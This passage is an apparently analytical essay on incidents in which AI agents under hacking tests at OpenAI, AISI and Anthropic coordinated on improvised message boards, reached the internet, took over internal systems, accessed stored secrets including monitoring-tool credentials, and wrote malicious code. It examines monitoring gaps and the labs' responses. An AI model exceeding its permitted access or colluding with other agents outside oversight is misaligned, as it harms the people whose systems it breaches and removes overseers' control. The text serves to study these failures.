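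OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The next day, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system, which OpenAI shut down and replaced. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

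OpenAI linked its agents to the attack 55 days after the internal team's observation and nine days after the main intrusion began. By then, agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

The decision of 27 June looks a little like normalization of deviance, since staff recognised odd behaviour, linked it to a known test and let it continue. But one decision can't show that a group's standards had drifted, and OpenAI acted when it found the more serious intrusion a week later. A simpler explanation is that the staff on call treated the activity as a technical security problem, and focused more on which system the agents had got into than on why agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were cooperating.

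AISI and OpenAI had both based their monitoring on an earlier idea of where the danger lay. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its only warning came from general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the test as it ran. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated on agents that its staff used for coding and focused less on research models that it didn't plan to release.

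Anthropic's lapse was more basic. Neither it nor Irregular had checked thoroughly that the test machines were offline, and nobody was reading the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic says that either precaution would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Blocking internet access would have been safer than relying on such a prompt, though the prompt would have taken almost no effort to write.

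Once they knew, the organisations acted quickly. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and on 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test had continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it, and the engineers at Morton Thiokol had faced the same burden of proof. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but people who know what an attack looked like can easily overestimate how well they would have spotted it.

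People outside the three organisations did some of the most effective work. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was probably less skilled at hacking than the agent that wrote it, but had the power to reject it. A member of the public who suspected the same kind of attack opened the code only inside a sealed environment. AISI nevertheless says that the margin was narrow in several cases, because it depended on someone's vigilance and not on a barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

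### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, some months before these incidents, Anthropic weakened a safeguard that applied to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company removed that pledge, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

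The case for changing Anthropic's pledge is that one company's pause does little good if less careful companies carry on, and it may leave them in the lead. This argument is serious, but it is strongest when competition is intense, which is also when a developer is most tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The old pledge was also weak because Anthropic had written it and could rewrite it. English kings had the same difficulty with their lenders until Parliament could hold the kings to their promises.

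The reports give no evidence that the change caused the incidents at Anthropic, which arose from a badly configured test. The company also stopped a set of tests for a few weeks in July when it found a problem. But pausing the development of a new model while competitors continue would be a much greater sacrifice, so the response in July is weak evidence of what the company would do in that case.
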